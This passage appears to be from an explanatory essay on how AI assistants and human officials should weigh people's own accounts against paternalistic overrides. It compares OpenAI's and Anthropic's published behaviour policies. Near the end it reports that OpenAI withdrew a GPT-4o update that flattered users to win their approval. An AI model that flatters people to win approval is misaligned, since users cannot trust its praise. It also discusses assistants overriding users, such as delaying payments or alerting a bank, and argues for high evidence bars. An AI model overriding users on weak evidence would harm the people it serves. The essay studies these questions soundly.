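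A developer who took the tests seriously would have the assistant ask about the payments before acting on a theory about them, and show her any conclusion it has stored, such as "under family pressure". She could then correct it, and the assistant would have to act on the correction. Asking has a drawback here too, since few people want to answer questions about their families to get a budget, but the assistant can limit its questions to inferences that would change its advice.

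Showing a user the inference can also be dangerous. A woman could be at risk, for example, if her husband looks at her phone and reads that she "may be planning to leave her husband." In that case, not storing the inference is better than storing it and hiding it from her. Users' corrections cannot settle everything either, because a patient who misuses painkillers may deny it.

Developers can also avoid deciding in advance how far to trust people. The woman who preferred staying at home to a paid job had to say so 22 times because the designer had fixed the rationality parameter at 0.1. If the system instead gave equal probability to 0.1 and 2, and still expected nine women in ten to prefer the job, she would have to say it only four times, because her consistency would count as evidence that she is reliable. A system with a fixed parameter cannot learn this from her answers. The calculation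 assumes that she could have answered differently each time, so the system should count only answers to questions asked in different ways and on different days.

The threshold for more serious overrides applies to AI assistants as it does to officials. An assistant that suggests a smaller payment to the brother leaves the decision with her. Delaying the payment or alerting her bank would require much better evidence, and the developer would need to have asked people like her how much harm a wrongly delayed payment does.

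### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that describe how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to help people pursue their own goals and not to steer them towards the model's agenda. If a request seems to work against the user's broader aims, the model may say so briefly, but should then respect the user's decision. OpenAI also tells its models not to flatter users, and to take more care when there is a risk of serious harm, such as suicide.

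Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives and to give weight to their long-term well-being without being paternalistic. When someone wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. Anthropic does not want Claude to encourage people to rely on it unless they would endorse that reliance on reflection.

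Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies agree on most ordinary cases. If a user asks for a tight budget so that she can keep paying her brother, either company's model should give her one, perhaps with a remark about the risk. The policies differ in emphasis. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the user's well-being in its own right, while OpenAI ties its model's concern more closely to the user's goals. Anthropic's approach may help a user who has come to expect too little, but it also gives the model more chances to misjudge her.

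What a person would endorse on reflection is also hard to establish. Infante and colleagues' objection to economists applies here, since the user may have no settled view for reflection to uncover. A model that asks her has better evidence than one that imagines her reflecting. Both documents state the companies' intentions, but neither shows how often the models override people in practice. An outside researcher could measure this by giving a model the same request from users who seem rich and users who seem poor, and comparing how often it adds a warning or withholds help.

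### When deferring does harm

An outsider's humility can do great harm to people in danger. If a woman with a broken wrist says in front of her husband that she fell, a nurse who writes down "fell" and sends her home respects her word but may send her back to be hurt again. The threshold accounts for this risk. If wrongly leaving the woman alone would be four times as bad as wrongly doubting her, the nurse should act once the probability that she did not fall passes 20 per cent. The nurse can begin by finding a reason to see her without her husband, which does little harm and lets the nurse give her testimony more weight. Calling the police against her wishes could get her beaten again, so it needs far stronger evidence.

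Misinformation usually calls for a smaller step than overriding a person's account. A father who refuses a vaccine because he has heard that it causes sterility may be describing his reasons accurately but be wrong about the vaccine. A health worker can accept his account and dispute the belief. Deferring to him on both would leave his child unprotected, and the child had no part in the decision.

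AI systems that learn from people's approval have a different weakness, because agreement pleases people whether or not it helps them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users found it excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as thumbs-up clicks. An assistant that calls every plan excellent may look respectful, but the user learns nothing from its praise. If the woman with the budget asks whether it is safe to put money into land with her brother, a humble assistant will believe her account of why she wants to and still ask whether her name is on the deed.
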